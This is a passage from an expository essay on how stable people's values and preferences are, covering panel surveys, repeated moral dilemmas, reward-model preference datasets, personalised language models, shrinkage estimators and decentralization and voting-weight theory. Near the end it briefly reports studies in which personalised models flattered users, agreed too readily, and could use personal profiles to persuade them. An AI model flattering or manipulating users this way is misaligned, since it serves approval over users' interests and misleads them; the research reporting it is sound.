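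About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change. Vaisey and Kiley then analysed the three groups of interviewees separately, using a different method, in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). The settled model fitted better in 71% of 536 comparisons and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. In the settled model, people sometimes depart from their usual answer, but these departures tend not to last.

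Four years may be too short to see much change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and found some lasting change on most questions, but it was small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, combined the data from both sides of this debate, which covered 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55–70% of the variance, lasting change for 3–8%, and error or temporary fluctuation for 22–37%.

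The figures for stable differences are probably somewhat too high, especially for the survey with only three interviews. Edelmann and colleagues estimated each person's stable position from the same answers they compared it with, so the estimate includes some of the error in those answers. With three interviews and a true reliability of 60%, this method would give a stable share of about 71%. Their model also assumes that people change at a steady rate, so it would count part of a sudden but permanent change as fluctuation.

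Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in people's views on all six questions about gay rights, a prominent political issue at the time. Support for legalising marijuana also rose, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. A society's average view can therefore change even if few people change their minds, and a rule that relies on old surveys will gradually become less representative of the current population.

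### Values and moral foundations

Researchers often estimate the reliability of value scores from *internal consistency*, which is how well a person's answers to several questions about the same value agree on one occasion. In the Dutch data of Smallenbroek and colleagues, it ranged from 0.62 for benevolence to 0.18 for self-direction. If 0.18 were the true reliability, correcting for it would raise a country share of 8% to 44%.

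But people can answer consistently over time even when internal consistency is low. The two questions about self-direction asked about creativity and wisdom, and someone might value one much more than the other every time a researcher asks. Repeating the same questions would reveal this stable difference, but researchers count it as error when they estimate reliability from internal consistency. Corrections based on short questionnaires about broad values can therefore exaggerate differences between countries.

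Measurement error also complicates the dispute over whether moral foundations are stable. Kevin Smith and colleagues, whose twin study found little evidence of heritability, questioned the twins in about 2008 and again in about 2010. They reported that scores for the foundations varied substantially over time. In Haidt's data, however, the two-question scales from the first survey had a reliability of 0.53, compared with about 0.71 for the longer scales from the second.

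The highest correlation we can expect between two imperfect measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

√(0.53 × 0.71) = 0.61

Even if nobody's moral concerns had changed, the scores would have correlated at only about 0.61. Correcting for this would raise an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.65.

Smith and colleagues compared the foundations with political ideology, which they measured with 23 questions. By the formula for averages, extending a two-question scale with a reliability of 0.53 to 23 similar questions would raise its reliability to 0.93. Ideology would therefore have looked more stable than the foundations even if it was not. As with heritability, this weakens their result but does not show the opposite.

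### The same dilemma twice

Opinions about particular cases can vary within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as life expectancy after a transplant, number of dependent children, past alcohol use and violent crimes. Every session had 60 choices, and the same six appeared twice each time. The researchers changed the order of the patients and features so that people would not recognise the repeated choices.

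The analysis covered 404 people who had completed at least three of the five sessions, usually no more than a few days apart. Depending on the case, they departed from their own most frequent choice 6–20% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin would do so about 34–38% of the time, rather than 50%, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. The answers were far from random, but in the hardest cases people departed from their most frequent choice more than half as often as they would have by tossing a coin.

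Choices were most stable when nearly all the features favoured one patient, and less stable when they were more evenly balanced. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports similar instability of 10–18% for controversial cases, with large differences between people. True instability may be higher, at least for the kidney study, because only 404 of the 1,410 people who started it remained in the analysis, and they were probably more careful than average.

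Some participants also seemed to change the rule behind their choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that a person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Some people used fewer features over time, while others changed with no clear pattern.

### Which answers should count?

People may answer differently when asked again because of error, their mood or situation, the wording of the question, or a lasting change of mind. The table shows how researchers can in principle tell these causes apart.

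| Cause | Same question minutes later | Weeks later | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | May differ | May differ, but no more often | May differ, but no more often |
| Mood or situation | Usually the same | May differ | May differ, but no more often than after weeks |
| Wording | The same | The same | The same, until researchers reword the question |
| Lasting change | The same | Usually the same | May differ, and then stays different |

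An aggregation rule should not count random error. Such error largely cancels out in averages of many people's ratings, but not in the percentages of a yes-or-no vote. If 2% of people hold a view and 5% of all voters tick the wrong box, about 7% will appear to hold it. In the earlier example, where 30 out of 10,000 people approved of torturing a child for fun, all 30 answers could be mistakes.

Error can also weaken the influence of some groups. If 70% of a group supports a policy, a survey will show 66% support when 10% of its members answer wrongly and 62% when 20% do. People who know less about politics give less stable answers, so a survey may understate how strongly they lean towards one side. Ignoring everyone with unstable answers would weaken their influence further, because it would exclude a larger share of them than of other people.

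After a lasting change, the newer view should usually count for more, since the person now has to live with the decision. But it can be hard to tell whether a new answer is better considered. Someone who considered five features of the kidney patients on Monday and only two on Friday may have worked out what matters, or may just be tired. Both explanations fit the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers also need to understand how and why people's preferences change. They leave open whether to use the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else.

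When a person's answers depend on context, more data may not show which answer to use, because each can be sincere. Suppose a man wants a harsh law on revenge killings for most of the year but a lenient one whenever he visits his brother's grave. On a scale of severity, the policy with the smallest average squared loss over time is the average of his answers, weighted by how often he gives each. But he might want the policy to follow his calmer opinion, or he might think he sees the matter most clearly at the grave. Deciding which state of mind to give priority is partly a moral question.

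## Preference data collected to train language models

Companies that train language models collect many more repeated choices than moral psychologists do. A typical rater reads a user's request and several answers written by a language model, then picks the best one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score that predicts how likely people are to prefer it. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

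Most surveys ask each person a question once and report how the answers are spread. In preference data, the same rater makes many choices, so researchers can also hide some of them and test how well the rater's country, other demographic facts, or remaining choices predict the hidden ones.

### One score for everybody

Reward models usually convert scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula:

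chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

The formula does not account for who is choosing. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a population in which 51% prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. A language model that always gives A disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. If the model's answer could depend on who was asking, everyone could get the one they prefer.

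The same data could come from a population where everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 51% of the time. In both cases the reward model would give A a lead of 0.04 points. But in the second population, knowing who is asking would not help, because nobody has a stable preference. The benefit of modelling individuals therefore depends on how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

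### Who made the choices

The table compares three public datasets, using figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The oldest comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues created Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Median per rater | Raters per request |
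|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

In Anthropic's data, 28 people made most of the choices. PRISM has many more raters, but no two of them judged the same answers, so we can't tell directly whether they would have disagreed. Community Alignment was designed to let us compare raters directly.

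The number of raters matters more than the number of choices each one makes. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a reward model's average error in the data can be from its average error in the whole population. With many raters, the square of this limit is roughly proportional to:

(variance between raters + variance within raters / choices per rater) / number of raters

Suppose the variance in the reward model's errors is 1 between raters and 4 within each rater's choices, and a company can pay for 1,000 choices. The variance of the average error is 0.104 if ten raters make 100 choices each, but 0.005 if 1,000 raters make one choice each. With only ten raters, it would never fall below 0.1, however many choices they made.

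The proof assumes that raters are a random sample of the population, but the raters in these datasets are not. Zhang and colleagues hired theirs through a data-labelling platform, although they also offer a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM's raters came from 75 countries, but more than 40% were from the United States or Britain and over 65% were white, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). Hiring more people from the same sources would reduce chance errors but not the bias from unrepresentative sampling.

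### Five countries and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate survey with much better samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to represent their country's population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each.

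In most cases, three of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey (WVS). One dimension runs from traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. Two of the three answers represented opposite ends of the dimension, and the third was balanced. The fourth answer was the default response of a language model, Llama 3.3.

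Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, and the distributions looked similar across countries. Most people were near the middle, but many fell into each of the four combinations of the two dimensions, such as traditional and survival-oriented. These dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the WVS, but they did not separate the countries here.

Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because their requests were not political. The WVS questions behind the dimensions are about topics such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, while a typical request in this survey was "Who were the Normans?" This fits the survey finding that the country share depends heavily on the topic. It also means a developer cannot use WVS results to predict how much users in two countries will differ in their everyday requests.

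The spread within countries is less certain than the similarity between them, because each person's score came from very few choices. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if evenly divided. People chose the default answer about half the time, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, which leaves three or four choices per dimension. Someone who picks at random four times on each dimension has a 15% chance of landing in any given combination, so every combination would contain many people even if nobody had a lasting preference. This randomness almost disappears in the country averages.

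Leaving out the default answer also removed one difference between countries. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other three countries in between. By my calculation from the five percentages, country accounts for about 3% of the variance in whether people chose it.

The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models, including Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and self-expression side. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

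Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers match only 41% of people's preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. If those models were exactly at the midpoint, about 38% of people choosing at random would meet this criterion. The 41% therefore mainly reflects the models' position in one corner and is weak evidence of how much people differ.

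The narrow range of answers also limits what developers can learn from raters. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raters who would have liked such an answer often could not choose it, so raters' choices look more alike than their preferences are. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. Older datasets such as PRISM probably understate disagreement about values.

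### Predicting one person's answers

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested how well different kinds of information predict an individual's answers to the WVS. They turned 253 questions into simple statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death", and built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog from the answers of 93,279 people. They then hid some of the answers of 800 of these people and predicted them. The table shows the results when answers on the same side, such as "agree" and "agree strongly", are merged.

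| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer worldwide | 65% |
| Demographic facts, including country | 67% |
| The person's own answers to 200 other questions | 73–75% |

Compared with always guessing the most common answer, using demographic facts about a person removed about 7% of the mistakes, while using the person's own answers to other questions removed up to 28%. Jiang and colleagues got 74% right without a language model, by finding the people whose other answers were most similar and taking the majority view among them. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, got 63% right with the same 200 answers and no special training, which is worse than always guessing the most common answer.

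The comparison probably understates the importance of country. The model that used demographic facts learned from at most 800 examples per question, or about 11 for each of the more than 70 countries. The test also favoured predictions based on people's own answers, because many WVS questions are closely related. Someone's trust in one group of strangers is a good predictor of their trust in another, but may be a poor predictor of their views on taxes.

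Even a perfect comparison would not give us variance shares. If 90% of people in one country and 60% in another agree with a statement, the best guess for a person from either country is "agree". With equal numbers of people from each country, that guess is right 75% of the time. Knowing a person's country does not improve that accuracy, even though 12% of the variance lies between the two countries.

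Predicting people's country from their answers can make country look far too important. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to guess which of five countries a person came from, using all their answers to a survey based partly on the WVS. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A model could reach that accuracy by combining slight differences across many questions, even if country explained little of the variation in answers to each one.

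### Profiles and demographic groups

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared demographic facts with short descriptions of a person's values as ways to predict that person's ratings. One language model wrote each description from some of the person's ratings, and a second model used it to predict the others. A description might mention a high tolerance for offensive language or a strong belief in individual liberty.

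The person's earlier ratings were generally the best predictor, followed by the value profile and then demographic facts. In the larger datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the earlier ratings. Demographic facts usually added little, except in a survey of American political opinion. There, demographic facts predicted answers better than the profiles did, mainly because they included political affiliation, which people can choose to fit their opinions.

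People did fall into groups, but these often didn't match familiar categories such as country. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people who had rated potentially toxic chatbot conversations into two clusters based on their ratings. The clusters preserved 60% of the useful information and predicted ratings better than country did. They differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. In the political survey, by contrast, one cluster was mostly liberal and another almost entirely conservative.

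These results agree with the surveys, where clusters based on people's answers captured much more of the variation than demographic groups did. The agreement is useful because many of the tasks are different. But the toxicity data came from only 160 raters, so the number and size of the clusters may be different in a whole population.

### Gains on real and simulated raters

If people's choices follow a few common patterns, a reward model can learn those patterns from many raters and then needs only a few choices from each new user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto and colleagues independently developed the same basic method. An answer's score for a particular person is a weighted sum:

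score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

Everyone shares the same features but has their own weights. Suppose one answer scores 3 for detail and 1 for formality, and another scores 1 for detail and 2 for formality. Someone who gives detail a weight of 1 and formality a weight of 0 prefers the first answer by 2 points. Someone who gives detail a weight of −1 and formality a weight of 1 prefers the second by 3 points. In practice, the reward model learns the features from the choices, so nobody has to name them.

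Shenfeld and colleagues tested this method on PRISM's requests and answers. Because PRISM has only one rater per request, they had language models simulate the raters and make 50 choices for each. With ten choices from a new simulated user, personalised answers beat ordinary ones 80% of the time. Answers based on instructions that PRISM's participants had written for themselves won 62% of the time. A language model also judged these comparisons, so the results show that the method can recover simulated users' preferences, but they don't measure how much real people differ.

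Barreto and colleagues' main experiments also used simulated raters. They defined 13 features, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs, and each simulated person liked or disliked each feature. After ten choices from a new simulated person, the reward model predicted that person's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. As we would expect, its gain over a single reward model grew as the simulated people became more diverse, but the researchers chose how diverse to make them.

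In a further test, the researchers used eight or ten existing reward models in place of people. These models were trained on human choices, so their disagreements were more realistic. Personalisation usually matched or beat the alternatives. But the researchers kept only cases where at least three of the models differed from the majority, which makes personalisation look more useful than it would be across ordinary requests.

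There is much less evidence from real people. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to make 15 choices each, then 15 more between personalised answers and GPT-4o's default ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some of this gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked. Giving each volunteer some answers tailored to another volunteer would have separated the effect of those changes from the effect of personalisation.

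Sorensen and colleagues used the choices of real raters in PRISM. They included only the first choice in each conversation, which left about six per person. Raters' earlier choices improved the predictions here too, but the result was less certain than in the larger datasets.

Much of what these personalisation methods learn may be preferences about style. The features that Shenfeld and colleagues found included whether an answer was formal or informal, and concise or elaborate. Some of Sorensen and colleagues' clusters for PRISM separated people who like simple answers from people who like comprehensive ones. Two people who both want short answers can still disagree about abortion, so a large gain from personalisation would not show that most moral disagreement is between individuals.

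### How well models match Europeans

Researchers also give language models surveys to see whose answers the models' answers resemble. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the most common answers of each of ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries who had taken part in the European Social Survey. They scored each person's match with a model by how close their answers were, averaged over all the questions.

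Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variance in how well people matched a model, depending on the model. Fifteen demographic characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much or less. Country and demographics combined explained 28% to 43%. Differences between countries barely changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar demographic mix. Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst.

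When the researchers used only the 21 questions about Schwartz's basic values, country explained much less of the variance than it had with the broader set of questions. This was true for the GPT and DeepSeek models and two of the three Mistral versions, and for these models country also explained much less than demographics did. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained much more than demographics. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader set partly captures each country's political climate and media. The overall pattern fits the surveys, where countries differed less on basic values than on many specific issues.

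The European figures measure how well people match a model, not how much they differ from each other. The seemingly larger effect of country here therefore can't be compared directly with the WVS predictions, where all the demographic facts together added only two percentage points. If a model chooses the middle of a five-point scale, someone who strongly agrees and someone who strongly disagrees match it equally well, so their disagreement adds nothing to the variance in the match, even though it is as large as the scale allows.

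Averaging over many questions can also raise the share of variance that country explains. Suppose country explains 5% of the variance in the match on each of 40 questions, and the same countries match better every time. If the differences within countries have a correlation of 0.1 between any two questions, most of them cancel out in the average, while the differences between countries remain. Country then explains 30% of the variance in the average match.

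## One rule for all, rules for groups, or rules for individuals

A language model can give each user a different answer, and countries can set different school timetables. In such cases nobody has to accept a world average, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide people up. For example, the number of hours a week that schools spend on religion could be the same everywhere, set by each country, or chosen by parents for each child.

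Let a person's *ideal point* be the number of hours they would most like. We can write it as a sum:

ideal point = overall average + group part + individual part

The group part is the difference between the average in the person's country and the overall average, and its variance is B. The individual part is the difference between the person and their country's average, and its variance is W. As in the six-person example, each person's loss is the squared distance between the rule and their ideal point.

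If one rule applies to everyone, the best number is the overall average. A person's distance from it is their group part plus their individual part. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the average squared distance is B + W. If each country sets its own rule at its average, only the individual part remains, and the average loss is W. If everyone gets their own ideal point, the loss is zero.

National rules therefore remove B/(B + W) of the loss, which is the ICC. With an ICC of 15%, national rules leave 85% of the loss in place. The ICC used here should be corrected for measurement error, because a mistake in answering a survey doesn't make a rule suit anyone less.

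Rules for smaller groups usually fit people better. Wallis and Oates, in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, attribute the benefit of local choice to fitting policy to smaller groups whose members want similar things. In the twin data on political attitudes, 10% of the variance was between countries and 34% was between families in the same country, so a separate rule for each family would remove about 44% of the loss from having one rule for everyone.

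These percentages depend on measuring loss as the square of the distance. Suppose that ideal points follow a bell curve and the ICC is 15%. If loss is the distance itself, national rules remove only 8% of it. If loss is the fourth power of the distance, so that very bad fits dominate, they remove 28%. For a yes-or-no question on which the world is evenly split, national majorities would reduce the share of people who get the option they oppose by a quarter, from 50% to 37%. A variance share is therefore only a rough guide to the benefit of national rules unless we know how much a bad fit hurts.

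### When nobody knows exactly what people want

Perfect individual rules require perfect knowledge of individuals. A school or a language model has at best a few observations of each person, such as answers to a questionnaire or past choices. Suppose that each observation is the person's ideal point plus a random error with variance E. The average of k observations has an error variance of E/k, so a rule set at that average has an expected loss of E/k. The group rule has a loss of W. The person's own average is therefore the better guide when:

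k > E/W

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) derives the same threshold for participants, such as hospitals, that can use only their own data or pool it with others. In its example, the error variance is 10 and the true variance between participants is 1, so the threshold is 10 observations per participant. Three participants with 5 observations each reduce their expected error from 2 to 1.3 by pooling. With 25 observations each, pooling doubles it from 0.4 to 0.8.

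For values, let B = 0.15, W = 0.85 and E = 1.7. The threshold is then two observations. With only one, an individual rule has a loss of 1.7, compared with 1.0 for one rule for the whole world. But these observations are very noisy. In Lauderdale and colleagues' American survey of policy questions, instability was only about 0.8 times as large as the stable variation, so even a single answer was a slightly better guide to what a person wanted than the national average.

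We don't have to choose between the person and the group, however. A mixture gives a weight of w to the person's own average and 1 − w to the group's:

average loss = w² × E/k + (1 − w)² × W

The first term is the random error that gets into the rule, and the second is the part of the person's individuality that the rule ignores. The loss is smallest when:

w = W / (W + E/k)

| Observations per person | Loss under group rule | Loss under own average | Best weight on own data | Loss under best mixture |
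|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 71% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.14 |

With two observations, the group rule and the person's own average have the same loss. The mixture has half that loss because their errors are unrelated.

The formula also works without our having to decide in advance whether values are mostly cultural or mostly individual. With the same total variance, the weight on a person's two observations would fall from 50% to 37% if the country share were 50% instead of 15%, and rise to 53% if it were 5%. In each case, the mixture beats both the group rule and the person's own average. If people in a country all wanted the same thing, W would be zero and the formula would give the group rule. Barreto and colleagues find something similar for reward models. When users agree, a model that doesn't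 use information about who is choosing is often better, because it needs fewer examples.

An approximate weight is good enough. In the example with two observations, a weight of 30% or 70% instead of 50% raises the loss from 0.425 to 0.49, still far below 0.85. The estimate for a country can also mix the country's own average with the world's. If a survey reached only 17 people in a country, once each, the best estimate would weight the two equally. With 1,000 people, the country's own average would get 98% of the weight.

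The weights given to an individual's own data and to the group average can be estimated from the data. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each to predict how often they would hit the ball successfully in the rest of the season. The players' results differed only a little more than chance alone would produce, so the method gave each player's own record a weight of 21% and the average of all 18 players a weight of 79%. This reduced the total squared error by 71% compared with using each player's own record, and it improved the prediction for 15 of the 18.

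### Who loses from the mixture

One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter. His early average was .400, and the mixture pulled it down to .290, but he hit .346 in the rest of the season. As Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, pulling estimates towards a common value lowers the expected total error but can raise the error for a particular individual. They also report that similar methods have this advantage in total error for a wide range of loss functions besides squared loss.

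For values, people with unusual views lose. In the example with two observations, anyone more than about 1.7 standard deviations from their country's average would do better if the planner looked only at their own answers. If views follow a bell curve, that is about 8% of people. A devout family in a secular country would get a rule that is too secular for them, even though the average loss would halve.

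As a remedy, Efron and Morris proposed limiting how far the mixture may move anyone's estimate away from their own data. With one such limit, the worst expected error for an individual fell from 4.6 times to 1.5 times what their own data alone would give, and the method kept 80% of its overall advantage. Clemente's estimate became .351, which was almost exactly right. More observations of each person also help, because they shift the weight towards that person's own data.

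### Local government

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates set out a general argument for group rules, now known as the *decentralization theorem*. If providing a service centrally saves no money and one region's choice doesn't affect people elsewhere, then giving each region the level of service that suits it best produces at least as much welfare as any uniform level, and more if the regions want different levels. Removing B in the loss calculation is a simple case of this theorem.

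If regions affect each other, local choice can lead to policies that are worse overall. A town upstream may spend too little on cleaning a river because most of the benefit goes to towns downstream. Suppose every region's policy misses the best level by d because of such effects. The average loss is then W + d² under local rules and B + W under a uniform rule, so local rules are better only if d² is less than B. An error of 0.39 standard deviations cancels the whole advantage of local rules if the country share is 15%, and an error of 0.22 does so if the share is 5%.

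Critics also question the assumption that a central government must treat all regions alike. Governments routinely build more roads in one place than in another. A well-informed and impartial central government could give each region what it wants while allowing for effects on neighbouring regions. The case for local choice therefore depends on what central governments know and how they make decisions.

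Local governments may not choose well either. *Voting, lobbying, and the decentralization theorem* shows that the theorem can fail in both directions if regions and the centre decide by majority vote, because a majority vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Uniform policy can be better even when regions differ and don't affect each other, and local policy can be better even when regions are alike and do affect each other.

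Suppose that three people in one region want 0, 0 and 9 hours of religion at school, and three in another all want 4. If each region votes separately, the first chooses 0 and the second 4, and the total squared loss is 81, all of it from the person who wants 9. If all six vote together, 4 beats every other number, and the total loss is 57. Separate votes do worse here because the first region chose what its majority wanted, while the loss formula assumed that each region would choose its average.

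If people move near others who want the same policies, B grows and W shrinks, which should favour local rules. But *Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility* (Bloch and Zenginobuz, 2015) finds that greater mobility favours centralization in its model, partly because regions that compete for residents provide fewer public goods. *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano) simulates households that choose between communities, and finds that the inefficiencies of local property taxes cancel most, if not all, of the potential gains from decentralization.

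People may reject a common rule even when the country share is low. Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi (2017), in *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?*, found that cultural differences between European Union members are about as large as differences within them. They conclude that the main obstacle to closer union is divisions such as national identity, rather than differing tastes. A Dane and a Greek who want the same law may still disagree about whether the EU should write it, and the country share does not measure that disagreement.

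### Personalised language models

Language models come closer than governments to offering individual rules, because the answer one user gets need not affect what others get. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. The model follows the majority on each feature of an answer, such as directness or formality, so fewer users get what they prefer on every feature as the number of features grows. If three unrelated features each split users 60 to 40, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

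Tests with real people have so far found smaller gains than this argument suggests. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) invited 530 participants in the PRISM dataset to return two years later and talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard model, and another was the same kind of model with a description of the user added to its instructions. The other two were trained further on PRISM, one on everyone's choices pooled together and the other with an adjustment for each person's own choices. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the standard one and the individually adjusted model 5.8 points above it, so most of the gain came from learning what a varied group of people liked. The model with a user description did worse than the standard one, largely because its answers were shorter.

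This could happen even if people want quite different answers. The mixture formula gives little weight to individual data when people hardly differ, but also when the observations of each person are few or noisy. Ratings of the finished models are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The adjustment method may also have made poor use of the data.

One objection to personalisation is that people's preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea replies that instability calls for better models of individuals. The formula partly supports this reply, since noise is a reason to give a person's choices less weight but not to ignore them.

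A harder problem is that people's choices may not reveal what is good for them. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the two models with further training flattered users more and behaved more like friends, and people rated answers with these traits more highly. The pooled model was also trained on such choices, so returning to one model for everybody would not solve the problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, add that models with personal information about a user may mention it where it is irrelevant, offer a narrower range of ideas and agree too readily.

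Some apparent effects of personalisation are effects of repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. For each person, the model either remembered earlier conversations, had a summary of their survey answers, or had no personal information. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

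Personal data can also serve someone other than the user. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) warns that a profile that helps a model give someone suitable advice could also help it persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how well this works. In one study, personalising political arguments had only a small effect, while in another, messages matched to people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive. Gârbacea argues that a model for the average user also manipulates people, by making them more alike. That is a reason to worry about such models too, but it does not make personalised ones safer.

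If models change what people want, the loss becomes a poor measure of success. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which personalisation can lead a population's values to converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all groups. The measured loss could fall throughout this process, because the distance between rules and ideal points also shrinks when people move towards the rules.

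### Other people's lives

Many outcomes, such as air quality and national defence, must be the same for neighbours, however well a government knows what each of them wants. Groups can have their own rules for some of these public goods, but each group's decision binds all its members.

Other outcomes can differ but should not, because they harm third parties. Some families might want a law that permits revenge killings, and giving each family its preferred law would reduce their loss to zero, but the formula leaves out the people they kill. Gârbacea similarly argues that language models may adapt style, tone and level of detail to the user's wishes and need safeguards on value-laden topics, but that factual accuracy and protection from harm should be the same for everybody. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) found that training a model to satisfy individual preferences can make it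 less safe.

It is harder to deal with people who care how others live even when it does not affect them directly. A parent may want religion taught to every child, not only their own. We can add this to the model by giving each person a second loss, equal to c times the average squared distance between other people's outcomes and the person's own ideal point. One rule for all then has an average loss of (1 + c)(B + W). Individual rules remove the first loss, but the ideal points of two random people differ by 2(B + W) on average, after squaring, so a loss of 2c(B + W) remains. The gain from individual rules is therefore:

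(1 + c)(B + W) − 2c(B + W) = (1 − c)(B + W)

For national rules, the gain shrinks by the same factor, from B to (1 − c)B. If people care half as much about everyone else's outcomes as about their own, tailoring is half as beneficial. If they care equally about both, full tailoring is no better than one rule for all, although a rule halfway between the overall average and each person's ideal point would still reduce the loss by a quarter. The variance shares are the same in all these cases, so we could not decide whether to tailor from them alone, even if we measured them perfectly.

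The formula also doesn't determine which of these concerns should count. Even in a seemingly private matter like diet, someone who thinks that eating meat wrongs the animal has the same kind of objection to a neighbour's dinner as to a neighbour's cruelty to a dog. Someone else may object to the neighbour's food only because it is foreign. Both objections could have the same value of c, but most people would want a law to take only the first one seriously.

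## Weighting countries in votes and samples

When a union of countries needs to set a single tariff or fishing quota for all its members, a council with one delegate from each country usually decides by weighted vote. Political scientists call this *two-tier voting*. If one country has four times as many people as another, its delegate's vote could have four times the weight, twice the weight or the same weight.

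*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) shows that existing bodies differ widely in how closely votes follow population. In the US Electoral College, California has 11.9% of the population and 10.2% of the votes, which is close to proportional. Under the older rules of the European Union's Council, Germany had 15.9% of the population but 8.2% of the votes, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.9% of the votes. Those weights rose roughly with the square root of population. Population matters even less in the Senate of Canada and the Assembly of the African Union.

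### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946, the statistician Lionel Penrose argued that weighting countries' votes in an international council in proportion to population gives people in large countries too much power. He measured a person's power by the chance that their vote changes the outcome. This happens only if their vote decides which side their country's delegate takes, and the delegate's vote then decides the result in the council.

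Penrose assumed that people vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. One person's vote then decides the delegate's position only if everyone else in the country splits evenly. With n voters, the chance of this is about √(2/(πn)), or 1 in 1,250 for a country of 1 million and 1 in 2,500 for a country of 4 million. A voter in the larger country is half as likely to be decisive, so to give everyone equal power, that country's delegate must be decisive in the council twice as often. In general, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the country's population.

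The rule concerns a member's voting power, which can differ from its weight, or share of the votes. If three delegates have 49%, 46% and 5% of the votes, any two of them form a majority, so all three have equal power. In a council with many members, none with a very large weight, power is roughly proportional to weight, and people often apply the rule directly to the weights.

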